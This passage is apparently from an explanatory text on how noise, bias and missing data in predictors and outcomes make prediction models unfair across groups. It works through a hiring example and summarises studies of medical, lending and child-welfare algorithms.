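The model with G harms able B applicants, who have to outscore equally able A applicants to get the same job. But its predictions are right on average at every score in both groups, so checking them against job performance would reveal no problem. The blind model treats equally able people alike. It disadvantages group A, whose members it rates 0.08 points too low on average, and the employer, who makes a few more mistakes. It also rates B applicants too high on average, and random error in the SAT may be one reason Cleary found such overprediction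 at one college. Even the blind model identifies a smaller share of B's qualified applicants than of A's, because more of B's are only just above the cutoff.

An employer who wants the fewest mistakes would therefore use G. The Stanford post gives two reasons not to. First, a group's lower average may result from past exclusion, for instance from universities, and can change. Second, if a higher bar keeps out able members of the group, others in the group may lose confidence and do worse on later tests, which would justify an even higher bar.

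### Equal noise, unequal losses

The post summarises Khani and Liang's *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2020), which studies the same problem with any number of predictors. The paper assumes almost ideal conditions: unlimited data, correct outcomes, one linear rule that holds for everybody, and the same amount of noise in each person's predictors. It compares two kinds of unfairness. A *statistical* discrepancy is a difference between the groups' average losses, where the loss can be the residual (outcome minus prediction) or its square. A *counterfactual* discrepancy is a difference in expected loss between two people who have the same true qualities but belong to different groups.

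With one predictor and a true slope of 1, their results for the residual are simple. A blind model has no counterfactual discrepancy, but its statistical discrepancy is

λ × |μ_A − μ_B|,

where λ is the share of the predictor's total variance that comes from noise. In the hiring example λ is 0.25/1.5, so the gap is 0.17, the distance between −0.08 and +0.08 in the table. A model with G has no statistical discrepancy in the residual. Its counterfactual discrepancy is (1 − ρ) × |μ_A − μ_B|, which is 0.2.

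Squared errors also depend on the groups' sizes and variances. If the variances are equal, a blind model makes larger squared errors in the smaller group, because the line lies closer to the majority. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, about two-thirds of people belong to a group with an average of 1 and the rest to a group with an average of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. The blind line is off by 0.27 on average for the larger group and by 0.55 for the smaller one. Adding G brings both average errors to zero, but two people with the same true value, one from each group, get predictions 1.8 points apart.

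Khani and Liang also added noise to real data on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students and those of 649 secondary-school students. As the noise increased, the blind model's gap in residuals grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were almost equal. When law students, 86% of whom were white, were compared by race, the gap in squared error also widened, to the minority's disadvantage. Since the noise was artificial, the experiments cannot show how much of any existing disparity comes from noise. But the pattern appeared even though the data violated several of the theory's assumptions.

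The two models also differ in how long a discrepancy lasts. If B's average ability rises to equal A's, the blind model's gap disappears at once. The model with G keeps deducting points because its training data include people from before the change. If the employer adds new batches of data, each the same size as the first, about 1/(K + 1) of the deduction remains after K new batches, so after nine batches B applicants would still lose about 0.02 points.

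Collecting data on more applicants would not shrink the original gap. But if the employer doubles the length of the work sample with exercises of the same quality, its reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and the deduction falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

Noise can also differ between groups. If both groups average 0 and the measure has a reliability of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, an applicant with a result of 1 has an expected ability of 0.8 in A but only 0.5 in B. A model that can fit a separate slope for each group will discount good results from B, which hurts B's best applicants because most employers hire from the top. Economists have studied this as *statistical discrimination* since the 1970s.

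### A bias against one group

Now remove the random error, and let ability follow the same standard normal distribution in both groups, which are equally large. The software lowers every B applicant's result by 0.5, so X = θ in group A and X = θ − 0.5 in group B. Over all applicants, the covariance of X and θ is 1. The variance of X is 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625, because each group's average result lies 0.25 from the overall average. The blind model's slope is 1/1.0625, or 0.94, and an equally able B applicant scores

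0.94 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47

points below an A applicant. Training on perfect outcomes has removed hardly any of the bias, because the model has no way to tell a B applicant with lowered results from a less able A applicant. If the employer hires everyone with a predicted ability above 0, it takes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, although the two are equally able.

A model with G learns to add 0.5 to each B applicant's result, and the gap disappears.

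If a model does not receive a protected attribute, two applicants with the same test result get the same score. This is fair only if the result means the same thing for both applicants, and in this example it does not. The example therefore counts against the common view that a model should never receive a protected attribute. That view has some support in law. Khani and Liang note that American rules against disparate treatment do not hold an employer liable for decisions that ignore the attribute.

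Real tests usually have both kinds of error. If the test deducts b_g points from everyone in group g, the best prediction becomes

E[θ ∣ X, g] = (1 − ρ)μ_g + ρ(X + b_g).

Take the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.8 and averages of 0 and −1, and suppose the software marks B applicants 0.25 points too low. The low group average lowers a B applicant's prediction by 0.2, and the correction for the software raises it by 0.2. These effects cancel, so the weight on G is zero, and an auditor who looked only at that weight might conclude that group membership is irrelevant. But B applicants' predictions are still 0.2 points lower on average than those of equally able applicants in the other group. A model with G corrects fully for b, whatever its size, but leaves the pull toward the group average in place.

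An employer who wants the correction without the pull could estimate b separately, add it to B's results and then fit a blind model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) presents a general version of this approach, in which the developer describes how the bias arises and builds that description into the model's training. Its example of a biased predictor is days worked in the past three years, used as a measure of job stability, which penalises women who took maternity leave even if they are no more likely to quit. The developer has to know the size of the bias or estimate it from cases with both the biased and the correct value. Adriaensen and colleagues rule out estimating the bias together with the prediction rule, because many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. Psychometricians have the same problem when they lack a trustworthy anchor item.

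Each of these corrections also has the weakness of applying an average to individuals. If half of the B applicants had never seen the software and lost a full point, while the others knew it and lost nothing, adding 0.5 to everyone's score would leave the first half underrated and the second half overrated. A sound test would serve them better than any adjustment. Patients, however, can't wait for a better medical device. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups, and that the low oxygen levels they miss are associated with a higher risk of death.

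### Records that are fuller for some groups

In administrative data, a predictor is often wrong because an event was never recorded. The entry is then 0, as it would be if the event had not happened. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies cases in which events go unrecorded more often for one group than for another. For example, American public agencies can usually see the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of the privately insured. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, singles out poor families because its data come from public services.

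In a small example, an agency scores 100 publicly insured and 100 privately insured families. In each group, 30 families have a history of addiction treatment. These families have a 20% risk of a bad outcome, compared with 5% for the rest. The agency's records contain all 30 histories in the public group but only 10 of the 30 in the private group.

A blind model gives the 40 families with a recorded history a risk of 20%. The other 160 families include 20 with a hidden history, so their average risk is (140 × 5% + 20 × 20%)/160, or 6.9%. If the agency investigates the 40 families with the highest scores, it visits 30 from the public group and 10 from the private one, although the two groups have the same true risks.

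Adding insurance type to the model helps much less here than in the software example. The model now gives a risk of 8.3% to a privately insured family with nothing on record and 5% to a publicly insured family with nothing on record, and both are correct averages. But the agency still visits the same 40 families, because nothing in its data distinguishes the 20 families with hidden histories from the 70 with no history.

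Akpinar and colleagues show that a linear model with several predictors gives less weight to the incomplete predictor and more to others that correlate with it. At a high cutoff, the model can in theory over- or under-select the group with less complete records, depending on how the predictors correlate. In their experiments, it nearly always under-selected that group and so over-selected the group with fuller records.

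They also trained a model on data about newborns in an American county to predict which children the authorities would remove from their families within three years. When they set the mental and behavioural health entries of all families outside Medicaid to zero, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than before, at overall selection rates below 10%. The true effect may be larger, because the original data already lacked many of these entries. Whether selection burdens a family depends on what it is used for. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme, on which they based the model, offers families voluntary help, whereas a maltreatment screening can lead to an investigation.

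Deleting the incomplete predictor, the obvious repair, proved unreliable. Without the health entries, the disparity between Medicaid and other families reversed, and the model selected Black families more often when the overall selection rate was below about 7%. In another dataset, which recorded prior convictions, replacing the zeros with plausible values failed because many of the zeros were genuine. Training only on people with nonzero entries recovered the correct weights, but the disparity grew when the model applied them to new people whose entries were still wrong.

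Akpinar and colleagues propose replacing each recorded zero with the average true value among people in the same group with a recorded zero. In the example above, that is 20/90, or 0.22, for privately insured families and 0 for publicly insured ones. Combined with a corrected training procedure, this considerably reduced the disparities with no visible loss of accuracy. However, they tested it on data from which they had deleted entries themselves, and a real agency would have to estimate how much is missing in each group.

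Patients with incomplete medical records may miss out on care. *Bias in medical AI*, a 2024 review, reports that poorer patients have less complete records because they receive fewer diagnostic tests and more often attend several institutions, whose systems may differ. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024), published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Zink, Luan and Chen compared the electronic health records of 134,513 Americans with the illnesses they reported in a survey. For 29 of 37 conditions, a reported illness was more likely to be missing from the records of people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it than from those of people with standard access. The differences were mostly modest. Among people who reported high blood pressure, it was missing from the records of 47% of the first group and 41% of the second.

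The researchers then trained a model on the health records of 52,046 people to predict who would receive a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66% of new cases among people with standard access, 58% among those with cost problems and 57% among those who had delayed care. Adding an indicator of access to care made little difference, much as adding insurance did in the example. Adding the patients' own reports raised the share of cases identified among people with cost problems from 58% to 69% and almost closed the gap.

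The paper's confidence intervals, about 0.6 points either way, understate the uncertainty in these figures. Only 0.6% of the sample developed diabetes, about 300 people across all the groups, so chance alone could produce a gap of nine points. The outcome was also a recorded diagnosis, which people with poor access to care may never receive. An earlier study by Juhn and colleagues found a similar pattern in children with asthma. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, reports that the study found relevant records missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of richer ones, and that a prediction model's error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter.

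### Race adjustment as a correction for poor data

Doctors often ask patients whether a relative has had cancer, and the answers are less complete for Black Americans than for white ones. A "no" in the record may mean that nobody asked or that the patient did not know. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, examined whether including race in a model can help correct for this. They used a cohort of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the American southeast, 69% of them Black and none with a history of colorectal cancer when they joined.

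Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). But a slightly higher share of them developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Among white participants, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so their answers gave almost no information about their risk.

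The researchers then fitted two models with the risk factors from a standard screening tool. The blind model left out race, while the adjusted model included race and an interaction between race and family history, so that family history could have a different weight in each group. The blind model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white ones, and the adjusted model came closer to the actual rates in both groups. The half of participants with the highest predicted risk was 66.1% Black under the blind model and 74.4% Black under the adjusted one. If doctors offered screening by predicted risk, removing race would therefore reduce the number of offers to Black patients.

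The models barely improved at ranking people. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who develops cancer above one who does not, rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. Both figures are low, since guessing would score 0.5.

Missing family histories probably don't explain most of the result either. If nobody reports a cancer that did not occur, under-reporting only means that some people who report no family history actually have one. If the true ratio is 1.74, nearly half of those people would need an unreported history to lower it even to 1.29, the top of the range for Black participants. False reports, chance or some other difference must play a part. In the adjusted model, Black participants without a reported history also had 1.38 times the odds of comparable white participants, which Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson attribute partly to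 differences in screening, access to care and environment. The family-history result held when they controlled for education, income and insurance. The correction may be useful whatever its cause, but it does more than fix one badly recorded variable.

The adjusted model also disadvantages some Black patients. It gives those who report a family history 1.38 × 0.56 = 0.78 times the odds of white patients who report the same. Even if a Black woman knows for certain that her father had the disease, reporting it barely raises her predicted odds, because the answer predicts little for Black patients in general.

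Many doctors oppose race adjustment because of its record. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than white patients with the same blood result. According to *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, these equations systematically overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in reaching the transplant waiting list. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson accept that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that an adjustment can do harm if the model overfits or the outcome itself is biased. In the software example, supervisors who underrated B workers by 0.5 points would cancel the correction.

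Others argue that race stands in for social conditions, which a model should use directly. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) cites a study of 48,170 Americans in which premature mortality was 60% higher among Black people, and income, food security, education and similar factors accounted for the whole difference. Health records rarely contain reliable data on these factors, but a rough substitute may be enough. PREVENT, a newer American score for the risk of heart disease, uses a measure of social deprivation instead of race and is at least as accurate, although researchers still disagree about how it affects who gets treatment.

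The PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk need cholesterol values, but *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (2026) describes a large health system where 52% of these values were missing and only 31% of eligible patients had complete data. Predicted risks there differed most from actual rates for Medicaid patients and people from the most deprived areas.

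## Bias in the outcome a model is trained to predict

An employer can discover errors in the predictors if the outcome is trustworthy. Suppose instead that the work sample measures ability perfectly, so that X = θ, but supervisors rate every B worker 5 points too low. The two groups are the same size and have the same distribution of ability. A model that receives group membership predicts X for A applicants and X − 5 for B applicants, which reproduces the supervisors' bias in full. A model blind to group membership fits one line, X − 2.5, to everyone and gives equally able people the same score.

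An auditor who compares the predictions with later ratings will wrongly prefer the model that uses G, because its predictions match the average rating in both groups. Without G, the predictions are 2.5 points below the average rating for A and 2.5 points above it for B. Giving the model G removed the bias when the software caused it, but introduces bias when the ratings are biased.

### Why the usual checks miss it

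Accuracy, calibration and error rates all compare predictions with the recorded outcome, so a bias in that outcome affects these measures as well as the model. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 workers, 50 of whom do the job well. Supervisors give a satisfactory rating to all 50 good workers in A, to only 40 of the 50 in B, and to nobody else. A model predicts these ratings perfectly, and an employer hires everyone the model predicts will be rated satisfactory.

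| Quantity | A, against ratings | B, against ratings | A, in truth | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The employer's decisions satisfy separation and sufficiency exactly when judged against the supervisors' ratings, yet the employer rejects one in five good workers from group B. Testing the model on new cases would not reveal this error, because the same supervisors rate those cases. The hiring rates differ, at 50% for group A and 40% for group B, but the employer can answer that group B has fewer good workers, and its records will support that claim.

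### Noise, bias and the wrong construct

How much harm an error in the outcome does depends on what it is related to. Let e be the recorded outcome minus the true one, and suppose that a linear regression predicts e with weights α on the predictors and γ on the true outcome. If a linear model would learn the weights β from the true outcome, it learns

(1 + γ)β + α

from the recorded one, as Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) show in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*.

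If the supervisors' mistakes are random, α and γ are zero, and the model learns the right weights given enough data. This isn't true when the random error is in a predictor. If supervisors avoid extreme ratings, γ might be −0.2, which shrinks every weight by a fifth but doesn't change the ranking of applicants. A bias against B workers gives G a weight of −5 in α, which does change the ranking.

Random errors can do more harm when the outcome is yes or no, because a good worker can only be misrated as unsatisfactory. The employer in the earlier example hired 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others in both groups, with 50 good applicants out of 100 in A and 20 out of 100 in B. If a random 10% of the ratings in each group are wrong, 50 people in A have satisfactory ratings, 45 of them correctly, and the employer hired 36 + 1 = 37 of the 50, or 74%. In B, 26 people have satisfactory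 ratings, 18 of them correctly, and the employer hired about 16, or 62%. An auditor using these ratings would report a 12-point gap in true positive rates, although the actual rate is 80% in both groups.

An organisation can also record an outcome accurately but choose the wrong outcome to predict. A hospital may know its spending on each patient to the cent, but spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. If one group has worse access, spending understates its needs. In the formula, this has the same effect as a supervisor's prejudice, since both give group a weight in α. An employer can retrain its supervisors or correct their ratings, but a hospital that wants to predict need has to find other outcomes.

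### Medical spending as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes this fault in a commercial algorithm that affected millions of American patients. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help. It used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical spending over the next year. In the health system the paper studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

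The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At a given score, the two groups went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was sound as a predictor of cost. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients, and illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure were more severe. Cost did not reflect this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) attributes the lower spending to structural racism that limits Black Americans' access to care.

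To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer's team simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models on the same predictors, changing only the outcome. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total spending, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable spending (such as on emergency visits), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting an outcome that combined health with spending cut this excess by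 84%, to 7,758, without new predictors or a fairness constraint.

The weak point is that these figures count diagnosed conditions, and a doctor has to see a patient before diagnosing anything.

### Combining several outcomes

Replacing one proxy outcome with another does not generally give parity, because parity on one outcome gives parity on another only if both have the same bias. Suppose that at equal need, white patients have 5 units more spending than Black patients and 2 units more diagnoses, with everything on one scale. If a model equalises spending at each score, a Black patient has 5 units more need and 3 units more diagnoses than a white patient with the same score. Training on diagnoses instead reduces the gap in need to 2 units, but the groups then differ on spending.

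Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, therefore treat need as a latent variable with several indicators. They used the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team released in place of the confidential records. Their eight indicators are the number of chronic conditions, total spending, avoidable spending, blood pressure, and blood tests for diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and cholesterol. The model has two parts:

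Y_j = τ_j + λ_j θ + ε_j for each indicator j,

θ = Xβ + γG + ζ,

where γ is now the weight on race and ζ is whatever the predictors leave unexplained. The first line is the factor model from psychometrics, applied to outcomes. The second predicts need from the previous year's records. Boeschoten and colleagues estimated both together on half of the data. For the other half they computed the expected θ with race set to "Black" for everybody, so that two patients with the same records get the same score.

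They compared this score with two others that predict spending. One was fitted without race and imitates the commercial algorithm. The other was fitted with race, then computed with everybody's race set to the same value, as before. The table gives the difference in chronic conditions between white and Black patients with equal scores.

| Score | White minus Black | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
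| Spending, fitted without race | −0.96 | −1.06 to −0.86 |
| Spending, fitted with race, then set equal | −0.58 | −0.68 to −0.48 |
| Latent need, fitted with race, then set equal | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |

The improvement is large, but it depends on assumptions. The data identify θ only if the indicators are independent among people with the same θ, so that need accounts for everything the indicators have in common. Some of the eight indicators almost certainly violate this condition. Avoidable spending is part of total spending, and diabetes counts as a chronic condition and also has its own blood test. The model also assumes linear relations and normally distributed residuals. The comparison favours the latent score as well, because Boeschoten and colleagues checked for parity on the number of chronic conditions, which is one of the indicators. Leaving it out of the model would have made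 the test harder.

Comparing need between groups also requires anchors, which are indicators that measure need without bias between the groups. Boeschoten and colleagues tested each of eight indicators for racial bias, treating the other seven as unbiased. At equal need, white patients' spending was an estimated 21.9% higher (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). But the procedure found statistically significant bias in all eight indicators, so each test relied on anchors that had been found biased in the other tests.

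One of the largest estimates, 0.45, was for chronic conditions. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these estimates. If the sign means the same for chronic conditions as for spending, white patients have more diagnoses than equally ill Black patients, as one would expect if white patients can see doctors more easily. In that case, when a score equalises diagnoses, as the latent score nearly does, Black patients are still somewhat sicker than white patients with the same score.

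### What a second outcome can prove

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal graphs to work out when a second outcome can reveal bias in the first. Spending and diagnoses, for example, are both effects of a patient's health. The paper calls a measure of this kind unbiased if it satisfies measurement invariance, with the true outcome in place of θ. If people with equal scores differ by group on an unbiased measure, the score also violates sufficiency for the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the score satisfies sufficiency, because a very noisy measure can show no difference even when the true outcome differs.

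The reasoning is reversed when the measure influences the true outcome, as results on a training course might influence later job performance. If group membership affects performance only through the course results, a score that satisfies sufficiency for the results also satisfies it for performance. But a score that violates sufficiency for the results may still satisfy it for performance.

Mhasawade and colleagues checked these relations on simulated data and then on the same synthetic health data as Boeschoten and colleagues. When a model predicted spending without using race, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made the two groups' spending equal at the 55th percentile, the cutoff for a doctor's review, but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so an analyst who looked only at spending would have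 counted the change as a success.

Including race narrowed Boeschoten and colleagues' gap from 0.96 to 0.58, which seems to be the opposite result, but the two teams used race differently. Mhasawade and colleagues' model uses each patient's actual race to make predictions, so it lowers Black patients' scores to match their lower spending. Boeschoten and colleagues used race only to estimate the weights on the other predictors, then gave every patient the same value for race when making predictions. This stops race from lowering a score directly and keeps the other predictors from gaining weight merely because they are associated with race.

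Mhasawade and colleagues assume that the number of chronic conditions is unbiased, but Boeschoten and colleagues' estimates cast doubt on this. If white patients are in fact diagnosed more readily, the true gap is wider than the one Mhasawade and colleagues report, and their conclusion still holds. But their method needs at least one unbiased outcome, and they don't explain how to identify a biased outcome without one.

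### Modelling how the outcome goes wrong

Researchers sometimes know from other evidence how errors get into a record. Mikhaeil and colleagues use the example of diabetes, which is undiagnosed in an estimated 29% of Americans with the disease who have no health insurance and 16% of those who have some. If 100 of 1,000 insured people and 100 of 1,000 uninsured people have diabetes, doctors will have diagnosed 84 of the insured and 71 of the uninsured. A model that predicts diagnoses using insurance status will therefore estimate an average risk of 8.4% for insured people and 7.1% for uninsured people, so the people with worse access to care appear healthier and are less likely to get a screening test.

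In Mikhaeil and colleagues' alternative model, each person has an unobserved severity that depends on the predictors and on chance. A person has diabetes if severity is above zero, but gets a diagnosis only if it is above a higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured. The model is Bayesian. It starts from *priors*, probability distributions that express what the researchers already believe about each unknown quantity, and updates them with the data. Diagnoses alone, however many there are, can't determine the thresholds, because more disease with higher thresholds would produce the same records, so Mikhaeil and colleagues set the thresholds using the published shares of undiagnosed cases.

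The American health survey they used also measured blood sugar, so they could check the result. Ordinary models of diagnosis underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. The model with thresholds came close to one trained on the blood tests.

There is no equivalent of a blood test for crime. In a simulation where arrests depend on both behaviour and local policing, the Bayesian model again did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes, but its priors were centred on the correct values. When Mikhaeil and colleagues gave it a wrong value for the relation between policing and criminal behaviour, its errors again varied by neighbourhood. They conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on assumptions about crime. Their model makes those assumptions explicit, so others can vary them and see how much the predictions change.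 The model may also need a person's group as an input, which anti-discrimination law can forbid.

### Fairness constraints on a biased outcome

Imposing one of the fairness criteria may not repair the damage. In the example of the 200 workers, requiring equal true positive rates would change nothing, because the rates are already equal when measured against the ratings.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports a larger test, which Baumann first published in 2023 with four colleagues at an Italian bank. They simulated loan applicants. Men and women were equally creditworthy, but bank clerks were more lenient about men's late payments, so women appeared in the records to repay less often. They used these records to train a model and impose each constraint, then measured the results against true creditworthiness. As the bias in the records grew, accuracy fell, and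 most of the constraints failed to produce even the kind of equality they define.

Only two interventions worked: hiding the applicant's sex from the model and requiring equal approval rates. Neither uses the recorded outcome to define fairness. The simulated conditions also favoured both. The other predictors carried no information about sex, whereas real data often contain proxies for it. The simulated bias lowered every woman's score by the same amount, so a separate cutoff for women could undo it. Baumann and his colleagues note that separate cutoffs would work less well if the bias also depended on other variables.

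In a companion simulation, women really did repay less often, for instance because of lower incomes. The records looked much the same, but equal approval rates now made the decisions less accurate. A bank that has only the records cannot tell which situation it is in, so its choice of remedy depends on what it believes about how the records arose.

### Sensitivity analysis

If nobody knows how biased an outcome is, an auditor can at least calculate how many errors would overturn a finding of fairness. Suppose that the ratings in group A are correct, but up to 5 of the 100 in group B are wrong. As before, 20 B applicants have satisfactory ratings, and the employer hired 16 of them along with 16 others. The recorded true positive rate is 80%, the same as group A's. If 5 of the rejected applicants with poor ratings are really good workers, the actual rate is 16/25, or 64%. If the 4 rejected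 applicants with satisfactory ratings are really poor workers, it is 16/16, or 100%. The positive predictive value, recorded as 50%, could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. Errors in the ratings don't affect the hiring rate, which is 32%.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this calculation. The only data the auditor needs are each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the recorded outcome arises, sets a limit on the share of records that could be wrong, and adds any further assumptions. A program then searches all causal models that fit the data for the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure.

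The method showed that, for models trained on 14 standard datasets, small shares of wrong records could make many fairness findings uninformative. The most robust fairness criterion was equal selection rates, and the least robust was equal predictive values. Most of the datasets had at least two problems, such as a proxy outcome and missing outcomes for people the organisation had turned down. In a dataset on incomes, the gap in error rates could reach its theoretical maximum when 5% of outcomes were wrong and 5% of the population was missing.

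These are worst cases, which assume that the errors fall where they do most harm. Narrower ranges require more assumptions. For COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, one can assume that every recorded offence was genuine and the only errors are undetected offences. If the chance of detection also does not depend on the predictors, the score's false negative rate is known exactly. In practice, detection probably does depend on them, for instance through the neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can give an auditor false confidence, and advise starting with as few assumptions as possible.

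### Whether a true outcome exists

An employer could object that all these methods require a true outcome, and that employee quality has none. Diabetes is a condition of the body, but what makes a good employee depends on what people at a company value. Fawkes and colleagues themselves describe employee quality as socially constructed. The employer could argue that if no true outcome exists, the ratings cannot be a biased measure of it.

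We can call a measure biased even if there is no single true value to compare it with. Obermeyer's team did not have to define health need exactly, because among patients with the same score, Black patients were worse off on many signs of illness, and the programme existed to help people with the greatest needs. A health system that denied there was any fact about need would have no reason to use the score. Ratings can also be inconsistent by the employer's own standard, if supervisors mark the same work lower when they believe that a B worker did it.

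The objection does count against treating a latent variable as the truth. In Boeschoten and colleagues' model, θ is whatever the eight indicators available in the dataset have in common. Adding measures of pain or of the ability to work would have produced a different θ and perhaps a different gap between the groups. Someone has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, which indicators belong in the model.

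The objection is strongest when the outcome is a person's judgment, such as whether a comment is offensive. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat such labels as measurements in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their model separates the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting tendencies and the labeller's momentary lapses. In one version, each labeller has their own truth, so two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

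Chew and colleagues applied it to 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and the reasons given for them, including their own. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that labellers later rejected their own label were only 0.68 times as high. They conclude that for this task separate truths describe the data better than a shared one.

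The study's evidence for separate truths is mixed. By the study's own rule, separate truths should make scores vary widely between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and reviewer, relative to the variation between items. The variance was 0.94 for items, but only 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs. The largest component, 1.16, reflects how strict each reviewer was, which is compatible with a shared truth. Four people are also too few to estimate such differences well, and the study did not compare protected groups.

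The employer could still borrow the design and have several supervisors rate the same recorded work twice, some weeks apart. Supervisors who contradict their own earlier ratings are making errors by any standard. If each supervisor is consistent but they disagree with one another, the employer has to decide whose idea of good work the model should learn. Ratings that agree both over time and between supervisors would suggest that neither problem is present, but the supervisors could still all share a prejudice.

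## Leaving out a relevant variable

Suppose the employer has replaced the unfamiliar software and trained its supervisors to rate fairly. The work sample now measures technical ability correctly in both groups, and the ratings reflect how well people do the job. But the job also requires skill with clients, and the employer has no data on it. Even if every predictor passes a test of measurement invariance, the score could still be unfair because it leaves out this skill.

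Omitting a variable is the extreme case of measuring it with random error. If a test of client skill had a reliability of zero, its scores would be pure noise, and the model would learn to give them no weight. However, an employer can lengthen a noisy test or estimate its error, and neither is possible without a test.

### When an omission is unfair

Measure technical ability, X, and client skill, Z, in standard deviations, and suppose that job performance follows the same rule in both groups:

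Y = 0.5X + 0.5Z.

The groups are equally large and have the same distribution of X, but at every level of X, A applicants average 0 on Z and B applicants average 0.6. A blind model that receives only X has to treat everyone as having the overall average of Z, which is 0.3, so it predicts 0.5X + 0.15. Actual performance averages 0.5X for A applicants and 0.5X + 0.3 for B applicants. The model therefore underpredicts B's performance by 0.15 and overpredicts A's by the same amount, although group membership has no effect of its own.

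In general, if Z has the weight β_Z and the model predicts the overall average correctly at each x, the error for group B is

average outcome − prediction = β_Z × (E[Z ∣ X = x, G = B] − E[Z ∣ X = x]).

This is zero if Z does not affect the outcome, or if people with the same X have the same average Z in each group. In the simulated loan data described earlier, Baumann found that omitting a variable generally produced no disparity between groups unless the data also contained some other bias.

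A difference in the groups' overall averages on Z is not enough. Suppose that Z rises by δ = 0.4 for each point of X in both groups. The weight that the model learns for X is then

β_X + β_Z δ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Group B might have a higher average Z only because it has a higher average X. The predictions would still be right on average in both groups, since X accounts for the difference in Z.

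Leaving out Z hurts a group more when that group is small. If only 20% of applicants belong to B, the overall average of Z falls to 0.12, and the model underpredicts B by 0.24 while overpredicting A by 0.06. An omission can also favour a group. If the groups are again equal in size but B applicants average 0.6 lower on Z instead of higher, the model overpredicts B's performance by 0.15.

The first version, where B is higher on Z, can show the effect on hiring. Suppose X and Z are normally distributed and unrelated within each group, and a good worker is anyone whose performance is above 0.15. The employer hires everyone whose predicted performance is above 0.15, which means everyone with X above 0.

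| Quantity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would be good workers | 42% | 58% |
| Applicants hired | 50% | 50% |
| Good workers who get a job | 79% | 71% |
| Hired applicants who are good workers | 66% | 83% |

A good worker from B is less likely to be hired than a good worker from A, but an auditor who checked only for demographic parity would approve because the two groups' overall hiring rates are equal.

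### Testing one predictor at a time

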